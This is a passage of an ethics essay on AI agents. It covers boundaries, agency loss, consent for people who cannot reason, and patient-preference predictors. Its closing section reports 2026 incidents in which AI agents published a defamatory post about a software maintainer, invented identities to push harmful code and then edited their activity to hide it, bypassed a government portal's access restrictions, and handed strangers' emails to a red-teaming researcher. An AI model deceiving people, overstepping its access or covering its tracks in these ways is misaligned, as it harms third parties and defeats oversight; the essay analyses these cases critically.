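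In the discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, one participant points out that viruses generally don't break through a cell's membrane. The cell lets them in, as it does nutrients. It is hard to explain why only the virus violates the cell's boundary without mentioning what is good for the cell. Critch could answer that the virus goes on to destroy the cell's decision-making, while nutrients sustain it. But this answer wouldn't cover an intruder that got in by a trick and left the victim's decision-making intact.

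### Breath, speech and a house in concrete

In the same discussion, davidad explains that an action pierces a boundary if it makes our model of the person less accurate than it would otherwise have been. The relevant model is one in which influences reach the person only through the usual channels. He then judges several cases:

| Act | Does it pierce the person's boundary? |
|---|---|
| Distracting someone by talking | Probably not |
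| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not |
| Keeping a cure from someone who is dying | Definitely not |
| Enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside | Probably |
| Offering a bad trade that someone will accept because of an advertisement they just saw | Definitely not |
| Showing them the advertisement | Maybe |

The concrete counts as interference because we normally expect people to be able to walk out into the street. But davidad adds that more concrete makes no further difference to someone who is already a prisoner, which is the problem of pre-emption again.

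An agent can wrong someone terribly without crossing their boundary, for example by destroying their food. One could extend the boundary to include property, but another participant notes that most people's food sources belong to a farmer. davidad would cover the case by making food one of the AI's positive goals. That might keep people alive, but it doesn't explain why someone has a complaint against an agent that destroys their food.

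davidad calls advertising a weak point of the whole idea. Ordinary speech does not pierce a boundary, because it enters through the senses and affects people in familiar ways. He thinks that some unprecedented stimulus might pierce it, but the familiar kinds of advertising are already bad. The AI systems that out-persuaded champion debaters did so with text alone, so a boundary that ordinary text cannot pierce would not have protected anyone from them. He suggests two possible additions. One is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from sending people messages at all, which would also stop such an agent from telephoning a clinic. The other is a separate test for deception, which would require the AI to model what people believe.

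Exhaled breath raises a different problem. When you share a room with a stranger, some of the carbon dioxide you breathe out enters their blood without passing through their senses. A participant in the discussion of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asks whether this is a violation, and if not, how much of a toxin you can give someone before it is. Nobody replies there, but davidad's other answers refer to normal "operating conditions", and that idea could apply here. Lungs normally take in other people's breath, so we could count lungs as part of the passive boundary and object only when the concentration becomes abnormal. But normal conditions can be bad. If a factory has always polluted a town, its smoke is part of what the residents' lungs normally take in.

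A critic of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* expects every definition of a boundary to have one of two problems. If the boundary is narrow, someone can torture or destroy a person without crossing it. If it includes everything that matters to the person, others will have to cross it constantly, and we will need a notion of implied consent to decide which crossings are acceptable. A supporter correctly replies that the critic has not proved this for all possible definitions. But the food and smoke examples illustrate both problems, and so far nobody has offered a definition that avoids them.

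### An AI that people cannot do without

The most worrying counterexample appears in the discussion of *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. In it, an AI automates the entire economy and waits until humans have forgotten how to run it. The AI then stops maintaining the machines, and people die because they can no longer support themselves, even though it never touched anyone's body or tampered with anyone's mind.

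One reply is that an AI that had agreed to support people would be stealing from them if it broke the agreement. But an AI could make itself indispensable without promising anything. Another possible reply is to use davidad's positive goals, which would require the AI to keep people fed. This would prevent the deaths but permit the dependence, and people who will starve if an AI stops working have already lost something, even if it never stops.

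One supporter of boundaries has suggested that boundaries and agreements together could also supply the default for measuring harm. Since nobody can directly control another person's decisions, the default would be for everyone to mind their own business, except where they have agreed to do more. By that standard, a farmer who doesn't restart a stranger's heart does her no harm, but a doctor who had agreed to treat her would harm her by not restarting it.

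This proposal is simpler than choosing a new default for each case, and it correctly implies that Batman does not harm Robin by keeping his own golf clubs. It works less well for laws that require everyone to rescue people in danger. It counts living in a society as agreement to such laws, which is the idea of tacit consent that Pitkin criticised in Locke. One could say instead that we owe strangers an easy rescue whether or not we have agreed to it, but then the default depends on our duties as well as on boundaries and agreements.

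### Losing options without losing welfare

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI can do exactly what people intend and still erode their power over their own future. An AI's actions shape what people go on to intend, so human intentions are not a fixed standard for judging it, though researchers often treat them as one. For a system that seeks approval, simplifying people's goals may be easier than achieving difficult ones. People might not notice that they are losing power, because they can still feel in control.

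By agency, Mitelut and colleagues mean a person's future access to options that lead to well-being. The person needs several valuable goals to choose from and the means to achieve the one they choose. This differs from Chai and Railton's use of the word for a set of capacities. A prisoner can still plan and learn, but has few options. The formal version is:

```
F_t    = Σ_i f(g_{i,t})
K'(a)  = Σ_i U_i(a) · f(g_{i,t+1})
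U_i(a) = 1     if f(g_{i,t+1}) ≥ f(g_{i,t})
         ζ_i   otherwise
```

Each g is a goal available to the person, and f measures both how much the goal would contribute to their long-term well-being and how able they are to achieve it. F is the person's total agency. K' evaluates an action, a, by the goals it would leave the person with. The weight ζ (zeta) applies to any goal whose value falls, so that a large gain in one goal cannot easily justify the loss of another. In the full version, the AI adds up K' for everyone an action would affect, then adds the approval it expects from the person it serves. It chooses the action with the highest total.

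The formula can give an AI a better score for eliminating an option than for damaging it. Suppose a student could become a nurse or a musician, and each goal has a value of 5. An AI's advice would raise nursing to 12 and lower music to 2. If ζ is −2, the advice scores 12 − 4 = 8, which is worse than the 10 the student has now, so the penalty works as intended. But if the advice eliminates music as an option, the value of music becomes 0, and the advice scores 12 whatever ζ is. Penalising the amount of value lost, as Richens and colleagues do in their formula for harm, would easily fix this.

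Mitelut and colleagues illustrate their argument with computer simulations. A simulated person repeatedly chooses at random among four options, which pay 1, 4, 10 or 100 units with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so all four are worth the same on average. An AI watches 10,000 choices and estimates which option is best. Over ten runs, it favoured the four options 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, although an impartial observer would favour none of them. The AI's estimates for the riskier options swing more widely with recent luck, even though it makes no mistake about what the person values.

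In the next simulation, random influences change how much the person values each option, but the person still chooses all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends the option it considers best and slightly raises that option's value. The AI's influence is only 1/200 as large as the random influences, but the person eventually chooses almost nothing except the recommended option. Giving the AI access only to the person's original values reduces the effect but does not prevent it. A fixed limit on how far the AI can shift a value preserves the other choices much better.

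A small influence can matter this much if it keeps pushing in the same direction. Ten thousand random steps of size 1 typically leave you only about 100 units from where you started, because most of them cancel out. The same number of steps of size 1/200, all in one direction, would take you 50 units.

The simulations had no human participants, and their result depends on the assumption that the AI's recommendations make an option more valuable to the person. They show what would follow from such an effect, not how common it is. The person can also still choose any of the four options but no longer wants three of them. This looks more like a changed preference, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories, than a loss of power. The student who can no longer become a musician is a clearer example of lost power, because she couldn't become one even if she wanted to.

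Still, the simulations show how loss of agency differs from harm to welfare. The person received significantly more reward with the AI's influence than without it. If reward measures well-being, the counterfactual account implies that the AI benefited them. John Locke described a similar case, in which somebody carries a sleeping man into a locked room with a friend he longs to see. The man wakes and gladly stays. His evening goes as well as it would have with the door open, but he has lost the power to leave.

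If a man learns that the room he stayed in yesterday was locked, he could reasonably be angry even though the danger has passed. He can say that it was up to him whether to stay. One could object that options matter only because we might need them, so that losing one is just a risk of future harm. That explains why a locked door is dangerous in a fire, but not why he could reasonably be angry afterwards.

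Mitelut and colleagues' measure of agency cannot fully capture this complaint, because it counts only goals that promote well-being. If an AI agent secretly made it impossible for someone to gamble, his agency would not fall by this measure, even though the AI had taken the decision away from him. If the measure counted bad options too, it would include the loss of his option to gamble, but it would also include the loss of the chance to poison himself.

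Competition is a problem here, as it was for Singh's rule, because buying the last concert ticket removes an option from everyone else who wanted it. Mitelut and colleagues recognise that no AI could calculate its effects on all of everyone's goals, and suggest checking actions against established rights, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That check would permit the purchase, but the measure of agency would then no longer be enough to determine which losses are wrongs.

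### Is a lie by telephone a boundary violation?

By Critch's definition, the AI agent's lie to the receptionist does not infiltrate her mind. The call reaches her through her ears, which are part of her passive boundary. Once we know what she heard and what she was already thinking, knowing the user's real state of health does not help us predict what she will do. An honest call would not infiltrate her mind either, so the measure gives the same result for both. It misses the lie because infiltration is influence from the outside world that bypasses a person's senses, and a lie works by keeping a fact about that world from reaching her.

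The lie also doesn't interfere with her decision rule in Critch's sense. Her rule is to find an early appointment when she hears that a case is urgent, and she follows it. Her rule can't be to help people whose cases *are* urgent, because a decision rule in his sense starts from what she perceives, and she perceives the same thing whether or not the caller is lying. To explain what has gone wrong, we have to mention what she is trying to do or what she agreed to, as the tests of shared ends and consent do. davidad's separate test for deception would catch the lie, but it would be an addition to the theory of boundaries.

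The displaced patient's boundary also remains intact if it includes only his body and mind. If we extend it to his place in the clinic's calendar, both the lie and the honest call from the woman with chest pain cross it. Saying that he opened this part of his boundary to urgent cases when he accepted the clinic's rules just means that he consented to those rules.

Loss of agency explains the patient's complaint no better. Both calls make it harder for him to see a doctor soon, and neither has much effect on his power to run his life. But loss of agency does help explain the receptionist's complaint. Mitelut and colleagues say that an effective agent must be able to predict the results of her actions as well as change the world. After the lie, the receptionist can still move any appointment she likes, but she can no longer tell what moving it will achieve.

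A single lie takes little of this power from her, and she regains it as soon as she learns the truth. If many agents lied to her every day, she could no longer find out by phone who needed a doctor soonest. The clinic might then demand written proof before treating any case as urgent, and a caller with real chest pain could no longer get urgent care just by saying so.

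## When the affected person is not a rational agent

The receptionist and the displaced patient are rational agents, who can agree or refuse for reasons. AI agents will also deal with people who cannot. A hospital's agent might schedule an operation for a baby, and a care home's agent might talk to residents who no longer know what year it is.

There are four main situations. Reason can be suspended, as in someone under anaesthetic. It may not have developed yet, as in an infant. It may be lost, as in advanced dementia. And some people are born with cognitive disabilities so profound that it will never develop. None of these people can consent, but they differ in what we can consult instead:

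| Situation | Considered wishes from earlier? | The person's own judgement later? | Wishes now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary unconsciousness | Yes | Yes | None they can express |
| Infancy | No | Usually | Simple ones |
| Advanced dementia | Yes | No | Often |
| Profound lifelong disability | No | No | Often |

Dementia causes the hardest disputes, because what a person wanted earlier can conflict with what she wants now.

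### What is left of each criterion

An infant has never consented to anything, so if using someone without their actual consent is enough to use them merely as a means, a father who shows off his baby to charm a shopkeeper uses her merely as a means. Formosa's exception for people who are not competent to consent avoids this result, but it would also clear a researcher who infects the baby with a virus to see what happens. Some other test therefore has to replace actual consent in these cases. Kleingeld presumes that an unconscious emergency patient wishes to live, as the patient probably did before collapsing. A newborn has no earlier wish to presume, so "presumed consent" can only mean that the treatment is good for her.

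Under O'Neill's test, all care that counts as using an infant is wrong, because she cannot stop any treatment by refusing. Under the revised version, it is wrong only if the person using her made her unable to refuse. The father and the researcher pass this version because nobody made the infant unable to refuse, but a care home that sedates a resident to stop her objecting fails it. Neither version accounts for a simpler type of refusal. A baby who turns her head away from the spoon is refusing, even though she has no reasons she could state, and her carer can usually wait.

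End sharing does better, because an unconscious man still has ends, such as attending his daughter's wedding, and a surgeon who saves his life serves them. A baby has aims too, but she cannot adopt someone else's plan or see that two plans conflict, as Kerstein's reading requires. A weaker test would require only that the agent's end be compatible with what is good for her. This would permit vaccinating her and forbid a painful experiment on her that only helps others. But this test has little to do with sharing ends, and is closer to Lindner and Bentzen's requirement that an agent's goals include something good for each person it affects.

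Rational endorsement is easy to apply to someone briefly unconscious, because Parfit's question is about the reasons she has, whether or not anyone can ask her. With an infant, we could consult the adult she will become, but what that adult approves of will depend partly on her upbringing. A man with a profound lifelong intellectual disability has no rational self at any time. If we imagined him able to reason, we would be imagining someone with different needs, who might want a library card and be bored by the music the real man loves.

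A person can be harmed without being a rational agent. The counterfactual account of harm requires only that someone can be better or worse off, and a baby is worse off if a robot drops her. People who aren't rational agents also have bodies, so bodily boundaries still apply to them. But washing, feeding and lifting someone all cross those boundaries, and if she cannot consent, someone else has to decide for her.

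### Who decides, and by what standard

A proxy is someone who decides on another person's behalf, such as a parent or a court-appointed guardian. Proxy consent has less authority than a person's own. An adult may refuse a lifesaving blood transfusion for religious reasons, but courts commonly order the transfusion when parents refuse one for their child. An agent also has to know who the proxy is, because a son who pays for his mother's care robot may have no authority over her treatment.

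The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual legal view, which ranks the ways of deciding:

1. Follow the patient's advance directive, if she left instructions while she was competent.
2. Otherwise use substituted judgement, which means choosing what she would have chosen in these circumstances if she were competent.
3. If she was never competent, or nobody knows enough about her, choose what is in her best interests.

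This order is justified because respect for a person's autonomy normally takes priority over doing her good. In practice, relatives often have to infer her wishes from little evidence. *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness*, a systematic review, found that relatives use remarks they remember, the patient's personality before the illness, and her present reactions to pain. Relatives or doctors sometimes argue that a written directive does not apply to the current situation.

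A person's best interests can depend on what she herself cares about, rather than on what any reasonable person would want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child who cannot understand a complicated medical choice but loves dancing. If one treatment would let her keep dancing, a good proxy will give that a lot of weight. Although this resembles substituted judgement, the proxy is not reconstructing an autonomous choice, because the child has never made one. If she also wants something that would destroy everything else she cares about, her proxy should protect her from it.

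Older children can give assent, which is agreement without the full authority of consent. American rules for medical research normally require both parental permission and the assent of children who are capable of it. A child who fails to object has not assented. Reviewers can waive the assent requirement if a study offers an important health benefit available only through the research. An eight-year-old's refusal can therefore keep her out of a study that would not help her, but it will not stop surgeons from removing her inflamed appendix.

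The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) challenges this whole scheme. It requires that measures relating to legal capacity respect a person's "rights, will and preferences". The committee that monitors the convention concluded in 2014 that best interests is not an acceptable standard for adults. It said that states should help disabled people make their own decisions, and that when nobody can establish what someone wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences. Suppose a man with a learning disability wants to keep smoking. A guardian who applies the best interests standard might take his cigarettes away, while a supporter would explain the risks in words he understands and then let him smoke.

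The committee's standard protects people from guardians who confuse their own tastes with someone else's good. It helps much less when a person has never been able to form a view about medical treatment, because interpreting her will then amounts to judging what is good for her. It also does not settle what to do when the will a person once expressed conflicts with her current preferences.

### The contented patient who refused treatment

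As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day and read a mystery novel in no apparent order, and he thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagines that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* considers whether she should be treated if she catches pneumonia and antibiotic tablets would save her. On Dworkin's view, ignoring the directive would be crueller than letting her die, even though letting her die may seem cruel.

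Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argues that we respect people's choices, even bad ones, because autonomy allows them to shape their lives according to their own values. People usually know their own interests best, but he points out that this doesn't explain why we let people smoke who think they shouldn't, or let a patient refuse treatment so that somebody else can have it. Someone with serious dementia can no longer shape her life by her values, so he thinks she has no right to have her present choices respected for the sake of autonomy, though she keeps a right to decisions in her best interests. A directive she made before losing this ability, by contrast, was a judgement about the shape of her whole life.

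Dworkin supports this with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. Suppose he has an accident and begs for a transfusion. Dworkin says that if the man is competent, the doctors should give him the blood, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. They should withhold it if the accident has temporarily deranged him and he would be appalled once he recovered. Since the man wants the blood and would later regret it in both cases, Dworkin infers that only a *competent* change of mind cancels an earlier decision.

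The comparison shows that expected regret is not enough to justify withholding the blood, but regret may still be relevant. If the deranged Witness gets the transfusion, he will recover and have to live with what he regards as a violation of his faith, whereas Margo will never regret the antibiotics. One could therefore respect the Witness's document and still give Margo the antibiotics.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser has long opposed Dworkin on this. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. One of her reasons, which she develops in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), is that people often overestimate how miserable illness will make them and underestimate how well they will adapt. Patients may also forget the values behind a directive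 and come to care about other things. She thinks that ending their lives without a clear threat to their present well-being would conflict with what we owe to vulnerable people.

Dworkin can accept that Margo is happy, because he distinguishes two types of interest. Experiential interests are interests in having good experiences, and they end when you stop enjoying those experiences. If you once loved playing with dolls and no longer do, giving you a doll does you no good. Critical interests are interests in having what you care about become real, and others can satisfy them without your noticing. If a sailor wants his wooden boat to survive, it makes sense to look after it for his sake even when he is dead. In the same way, Dworkin thinks, we can spare Margo a life she thought degrading for her sake, though the thought no longer troubles her.

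This explains how a past wish can still matter, but Margo would die if her directive were followed, whereas the sailor loses nothing when the boat is looked after. Several philosophers also deny that a person's present wishes count for so little once she loses autonomy in Dworkin's sense. Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry on advance directives, points out that autonomy combines an ability to value things with an ability to act on those values. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may be too confused to plan a visit to her family and still value her family deeply. Jaworska thinks that her present values should then guide her care, and that a proxy should do the planning. Seana Shiffrin requires even less, holding that there is a reason to respect a person's choices as long as she can make them and control her experiences through them. *Advance decisions in dementia*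 similarly argues that patients keep some right to autonomy in the present because it gives them a sense of liberty.

The dispute would change if Margo were literally a different person from the one who signed the directive. Some philosophers hold that personal identity depends on memory and other psychological connections, which severe dementia can destroy. Dworkin rejects this view, but admits that many of his conclusions would fail if it were true. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock think the earlier person would still have authority, provided that her successor had lost too many capacities to be a person. They compare this authority to a property right, like the right to decide what happens to one's corpse. But Margo, unlike a corpse, still has feelings and enjoys painting.

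Jeff McMahan accepts that the patient is still the same individual, but holds that she has less reason to care about her earlier self's interests when few psychological ties connect them. He still sides with the earlier self, partly because he doubts that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in continuing to live. Jaworska replies that a period of senility can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, whereas the patient's survival is at stake now. Dresser's and Jaworska's position seems more convincing in Margo's case. The case would be different if Margo kept pulling out a feeding tube that her directive had refused, because her earlier and present wishes would then agree.

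### Why people without reason have claims at all

Even when we know whose wishes to follow, we still need to explain why a being that cannot reason has any claim on us. Kant's Formula of Humanity protects "humanity", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing work by Patrick Kain and David Sussman, leaves open what he meant by the word. He may have meant everyone who is genetically human, or only beings with capacities such as setting and pursuing ends, which would exclude newborns.

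In *Kant's Defense of Human Moral Status* (2009), Kain defends a broad reading, on which Kant's views about biology and freedom imply that all human beings have a basic predisposition to rational agency, including those who cannot yet exercise it or never will. The main objection is that when someone's brain could never support reasoning, attributing this predisposition to them seems to tell us only that their parents were human. Kant's formula also doesn't directly protect animals, since he thought that our duties concerning them are duties to ourselves.

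Scanlon's test faces a similar difficulty, because a baby cannot reject a principle. For beings who cannot speak for themselves, Scanlon considers imagining a trustee and asking whether the trustee could reasonably reject a principle on their behalf. This gives the baby a place in Scanlon's method, which compares one person's objection with another's. But the trustee has to know what is good for the baby before objecting to anything, so the test still depends on a judgment about her best interests. It is harder to say which beings should get a trustee. Babies can't argue, so the fact that hens can't either is not enough reason to deny them one, and a trustee for hens could object to most egg production.

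Christine Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures* (2018) offers an argument that covers animals directly:

1. Rational beings need reasons for what they do, so they must regard some of their ends as worth pursuing, and hence as good absolutely.
2. Nothing is good except by being good *for* someone. People's ends matter because people matter, so by pursuing them we treat ourselves as ends in ourselves.
3. What we value in ourselves, when we do this, is that things can be good or bad for us.
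4. Things can be good or bad for other animals too, so consistency commits us to regarding them as ends in themselves.

Korsgaard's *Precis of Fellow Creatures* (2022) borrows from Aristotle to explain how things can be good for an animal. Whatever helps something perform its function is good for it, and an organism's function is to survive and reproduce. Animals also pursue what is good for them and experience their own condition as pleasant or painful. According to *Fellow Creatures* in The Philosophers' Magazine, reason matters on this view because it is part of *our* good. Respecting a human being means respecting her choices, while respecting another kind of animal means respecting whatever its good requires. Korsgaard regards infants as rational creatures at an early stage of life, not as a separate, non-rational type of creature.

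*Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (2021) objects mainly to the Kantian starting point, not to its extension to animals. The starting point is open to dispute because someone may try hard to win at chess because winning matters to her, without thinking that her victory is good absolutely or that anyone else has reason to promote it. If she can do this without being irrational, the argument fails at its first step. But it then also fails to establish duties to other people, so the objection gives no special reason to exclude animals.

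Another problem is that creatures' interests can conflict. Korsgaard, in *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace*, denies that there is any point of view from which we could plausibly rank the creatures for whom things are good. A pest-control agent that finds rats in a child's bedroom still has to choose between the rats and the child. Perhaps it should compare what each stands to lose, but that is difficult when a rat's whole life is at stake and the child faces only a small risk of disease.

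### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

Many decisions for unconscious patients depend on substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to decide the same way. An AI system could at most help answer the factual question.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a vegetative state and needs a feeding tube. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Earlier researchers had proposed predicting such wishes from surveys of people of similar age and background. Critics replied that this would not respect S's autonomy, because other people's preferences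 might have nothing to do with her reasons.

Earp and colleagues propose training a language model further on S's own emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. The model might predict that she would want tube feeding even if most women like her would not. It would also estimate how certain she would have been and how much say she would have given her family. They argue that the model could help without being very accurate. When it is medically unclear which treatment is best, human proxies predict patients' choices only slightly better than chance, and many find the responsibility distressing.

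In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) try to answer several objections from critics. Language models change their answers when a question is reworded, and they may fall back on common opinions from their original training when a patient's views are unusual. People also present a polished version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can reduce the technical problems and use better data, that people also manage how they come across in ordinary advance care planning, and that human proxies make many mistakes. They endorse another commentator's suggestion about the predictors: "let's build them and find out".

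*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient's digital records contain relevant evidence of her wishes, people can use that evidence directly, and if the records contain none, the predictor has nothing reliable to work with. For example, Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor reporting that John once wrote in an email that he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate. A search program could find that email, and his family could judge it for themselves. The predictor is most useful when the records contain hundreds of faint clues and none is decisive, but its predictions are then also hardest for a family to check.

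No test so far comes close to a real decision for a patient like S:

- *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The best models were right up to 70.6% of the time, and all of them did better than the participants' partners. Two of the developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier criticised the proposal by Earp and colleagues.
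- Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of choices between hypothetical treatments. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers per person to 64% with ten, and then levelled off.
- In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), language models that imitated particular people predicted less than 60% of those people's individual choices in one study. The choices were not about medical treatment.
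- Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, found 86.7% agreement with an agent designed for advance care planning. This is encouraging, but people may agree with an answer that they would not have given themselves.

A figure of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how people's answers were split. If seven in ten people wanted resuscitation, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 70% of the time without using any information about the individual. The Swiss models did better than partners on the same question, which counts in their favour.

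Even a perfect predictor would not settle Margo's case. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes predicting what a patient now wants for her future from predicting what the future person will want. It reports that about 30% of patients change their preferences in unpredictable ways. A model trained on Margo's old letters might correctly predict that she would refuse the antibiotics. Dworkin would consider that strong evidence about what to do, while Dresser would say that it leaves out the woman who is now enjoying her painting.

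### The husband who is "at work"

Suppose a care home uses an AI agent to keep residents company. Every afternoon, a woman with advanced dementia asks it where her husband is. He died six years ago, and when someone tells her, she grieves as though hearing it for the first time. By the next day she has forgotten. The agent tells her he is at work, and she goes back to her tea.

Compared with telling her the truth, the lie benefits her, since it spares her an hour of grief that she will not remember. But the agent could instead ask how they met, or say that she must be missing him. If that would comfort her just as well, the lie is no better for her. It may be worse if she then waits by the door at six o'clock and grows frightened when he doesn't come.

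Like the receptionist, she cannot refuse a lie she doesn't recognise, so the dementia is not what makes it a deception. Whether she can share the agent's end depends on why it lies. If its end is to comfort her, she can share it, at least in the weaker sense that the end is good for her. If the home has told the agent to keep residents quiet so it can employ fewer staff, the agent's end may conflict with what she needs, even if it uses the same words.

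Her earlier wishes matter too. If she had told her daughter, while she was well, that nobody should keep breaking the news to her, Dworkin and Dresser could both accept the lie. But if she had always insisted that people tell her the truth, however painful, Dworkin would have a reason to prefer honesty, while Dresser would ask how hearing the truth affects her now.

A trustee could consider the general rule the agent acts on. Nearly anyone may develop dementia, and most people would have good reason to reject a rule that lets carers lie whenever it makes a patient easier to manage. They would fear that staff would lie about money or medicines, and that the lies would start while they could still notice them. They would have less reason to reject a rule that allows a comforting lie only when gentler answers have failed and people who know the patient have good evidence that she would have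 wanted it. Human carers sometimes lie because they are exhausted, but an AI agent doesn't get tired, so it has less excuse for not trying the gentler answers first.

### A two-year-old loses the Tuesday appointment

Suppose the patient the receptionist moves from Tuesday to Friday is a two-year-old girl with an ear infection. The agent's lie makes her worse off in the same way as it does the adult. She has three more days of earache, and nobody can explain to her why it continues or when it will stop. But she was not looking forward to Tuesday, so she is not disappointed.

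The adult patient may have accepted the clinic's rule about urgent cases. The girl's mother accepted it on her behalf when she registered her. Like the adult's own consent, the mother's consent allows the clinic to put the woman with chest pain ahead, but not the agent's user. But a proxy has less freedom to be generous. The adult could give his appointment to a friend who found Tuesday more convenient. The mother should not give away her daughter's appointment for that reason, because her daughter would be the one in pain.

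Parfit's test gives the same result if a trustee weighs the reasons on the girl's behalf. The trustee could accept the delay to help the woman with chest pain, who might die, but not to help a user who is no worse off than the girl. We don't have to ask whether the girl would have been altruistic, because the trustee represents her interests. Korsgaard's view implies that the girl's earache matters for her own sake and not only because it upsets her mother.

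It is harder to say whether anyone owes the girl herself anything. On Darwall's account, they do only if she has the authority to hold others to their duties, and a two-year-old cannot exercise it. If that means she has no complaint, someone who hits her wrongs only her parents, which is absurd. We could say instead that she already has the authority and her mother exercises it for her until she is old enough. This seems right, but it makes the girl's protection depend in practice on her mother finding out about the lie, because the girl will have forgotten the earache by the time she can ask questions for herself.

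## The criteria applied to recorded acts of AI agents

The clinic case is hypothetical, but in 2026 AI agents did similar things to real people. One agent attacked the reputation of a volunteer who had rejected its work, and another invented several people to deceive a volunteer. A third opened files that an Australian government agency had closed to the public, and a fourth gave other people's emails to a man who had no right to them.

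### The Matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is an unpaid maintainer who helps decide which changes go into Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing graphs. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human who understands the new code to take part. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then looked up his past contributions and personal information. It published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, and presented some invented details as fact. The agent also replied to the closed proposal with a link to the post, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted at the time.

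The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent asked about comments, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. A file describing the agent's personality included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". The agent's immediate aim in the post was apparently to shame Shambaugh into accepting the code. But Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain wasn't worthwhile, so they would have rejected the change whoever had written it.

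People still dispute who decided on the attack. The operator denies ordering the post or reading it beforehand. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instructions, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. Shambaugh found that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the post eight hours in, which suggests that software was running it but doesn't show what the operator had told the software to do. A day after the attack, the agent published an apology, which heise online's *WTF* quotes, but left the attack online.

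### The maintainer and the invented contributors

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced AI models can do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in July in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave them access to the live internet and switched off filters that normally block misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. Agents built on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

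In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to persuade them to run harmful code. One member of the public suspected the code was harmful and opened it only in an isolated environment.

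The agent was trying to solve the challenge. AISI had neither told it to deceive anyone nor told it not to. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others it behaved this way even though it had what it needed. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test. The technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves open whether the agent took these people to be real, and AISI says that its analysis so far gives a mixed picture.

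### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test, using a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), the site blocked access to some of the information, and the agent bypassed the restrictions. It opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, by writing to a public mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

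The agency is the most obvious victim, but it is less clear whether the agent affected anyone else. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its review found no evidence of access to patient records. The government also believes the agent saw no personal information but is still investigating, and three other agencies may be affected.

### The mailbox

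In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts and access to a chat server, and invited twenty researchers to try to make them misbehave over two weeks. One researcher told Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, that he urgently needed a list of recent emails. Ash gave him the sender and subject of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash gave him the full text of nine emails unrelated to him.

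Ash was trying to help with a problem that the researcher had largely made up. The study shows that this can happen but not how often, because it was designed to find weaknesses. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the person who asked, the owner or a developer should be held responsible for such an act. They attribute failures like this one partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom an agent serves, whom else it affects and what it owes each of them. Without one, agents tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or forceful. The people who had written the emails weren't in the conversation, so they were none of these.

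### Where the criteria disagree

The table shows whether each criterion counts against what the agent did to the person or organisation most directly affected.

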